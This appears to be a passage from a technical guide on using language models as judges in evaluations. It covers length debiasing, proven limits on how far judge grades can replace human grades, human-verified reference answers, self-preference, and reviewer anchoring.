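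Evaluators sometimes try to do without human grades by correcting the judge model for a known preference, such as one for long answers, but this can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, length correlated with human-rated quality at 0.79, and correcting the judge for length made it worse at picking out the best summaries. The correction helped on another test, where human labelers did not favor longer answers. Evaluators could tell which case applied only from human labels.

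### How much human grading a judge can save

In the example with two models, the judge's grades add little precision. If the evaluator used only the 200 human grades per model, the lead would have a standard error of 4.4 points instead of 4. Giving the judge's grades the best possible weight lowers it to about 3.6. Even if the judge graded thousands of responses, its grades add only as much precision as about 70 to 110 extra human grades per model.

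Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is a general problem. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones, then using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of human grades by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This holds for right-or-wrong grades, random samples and any method that gives unbiased scores. The formula doesn't include the number of responses the judge grades, so grading more responses can't raise the limit.

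They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the true grades is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score. The factor is then at most 2, so a judge can save at most half of the human work. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. The judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers, so its verdicts are little help in identifying the wrong ones. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit on the factor rises to 4.

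The condition describes a new model that is better than the existing ones, which is when people most want a judge's help and when leaving the judge uncorrected is most dangerous. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models answer the same 80 correctly plus 5 and 15 more. If the judge uses its own answers as the key, it marks those extra correct answers wrong. The models score 95 and 85, so the weaker of the two ranks first.

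A judge can agree with people on most grades and still score models inaccurately. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but finds none of the mistakes. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of grades can overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5, so the agreement rate alone can confirm the order of two models only if the judge puts them more than 10 points apart.

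Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limits for real judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below 2. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no helped a little. These models are now old, but the limit depends on how good the judge is compared with the model it grades, so improving both doesn't remove it.

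The proof allows an exception when grading a task is much easier than doing it, because a judge can then be far more accurate than the model it grades. Giving the judge a reliable answer key is one way to make grading easier.

### Reference answers that people have written or checked

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps. Six models answered 200 questions, mostly on business and finance, and three people with finance degrees marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with a human-written one. These are the kappas between two of the judges and the human graders when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

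| Judge | Could the judge answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The human references made by far the most difference on questions the judge couldn't answer. On those, the judge's own reference was wrong, so it didn't help and may have done harm. With a human reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B judged single answers better than GPT-4o did with its own reference (0.63 against 0.52).

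The references had to be correct, but people didn't necessarily have to write them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own references, once people had confirmed they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. References that people had deliberately made wrong gave 0.21, well below the 0.46 for no reference. Each new question and its reference took about an hour to prepare, and confirming a model's answer should usually be quicker than writing one.

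Human references also reduced self-preference. Judges wrongly passed their own answers more often than other models' answers whichever reference they had, but the gap was largest when they had no reference or one they had written. Krumdick and colleagues warn that even a verified reference may increase self-preference if the judge wrote it. A model's answer can resemble a reference it wrote in wording and method as well as in the result, so test builders who verify model-written references should preferably take them from a model that is neither a judge nor being tested.

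The benefit of human references may be somewhat overstated, because the people who graded the answers saw the same human-written references as the judges. If a reference contained a mistake, both would tend to repeat it and would appear to agree. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, since each new reference was checked at least twice.

### Reviewers who see the answer first

The same problem, called anchoring, can arise whenever reviewers see a model's suggestion before they form their own opinion. They may only check that the answer looks plausible instead of working it out themselves. The reviewers of RankJudge had to decide whether each pair matched its intended flaw, so they knew which flaw to look for. Krumdick and colleagues gave the reference to every grader, so we can't tell from their results how much it influenced the graders.

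Anchoring would make a biased judge look better than it is. In the example with two models, the judge overstates the first model's score by 6 points. Suppose the reviewers see the judge's grades and accept half of the ones they would otherwise have changed. The measured overstatement falls to about 3 points, and the corrected score is 79% instead of 76%. The reviewers' grades also differ from the judge's less often, so the standard deviation of the differences drops from 0.4 to about 0.28, and the wrong result appears more precise than the right one.

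Test builders can avoid this by having reviewers record their own answer or grade before they see the model's. That takes longer, particularly for hard questions. If they don't have time to do it for the whole sample, they can do it for a random half and compare the two halves. If the reviewers who answered first disagree with the model clearly more often, that would show that the others had deferred to it.
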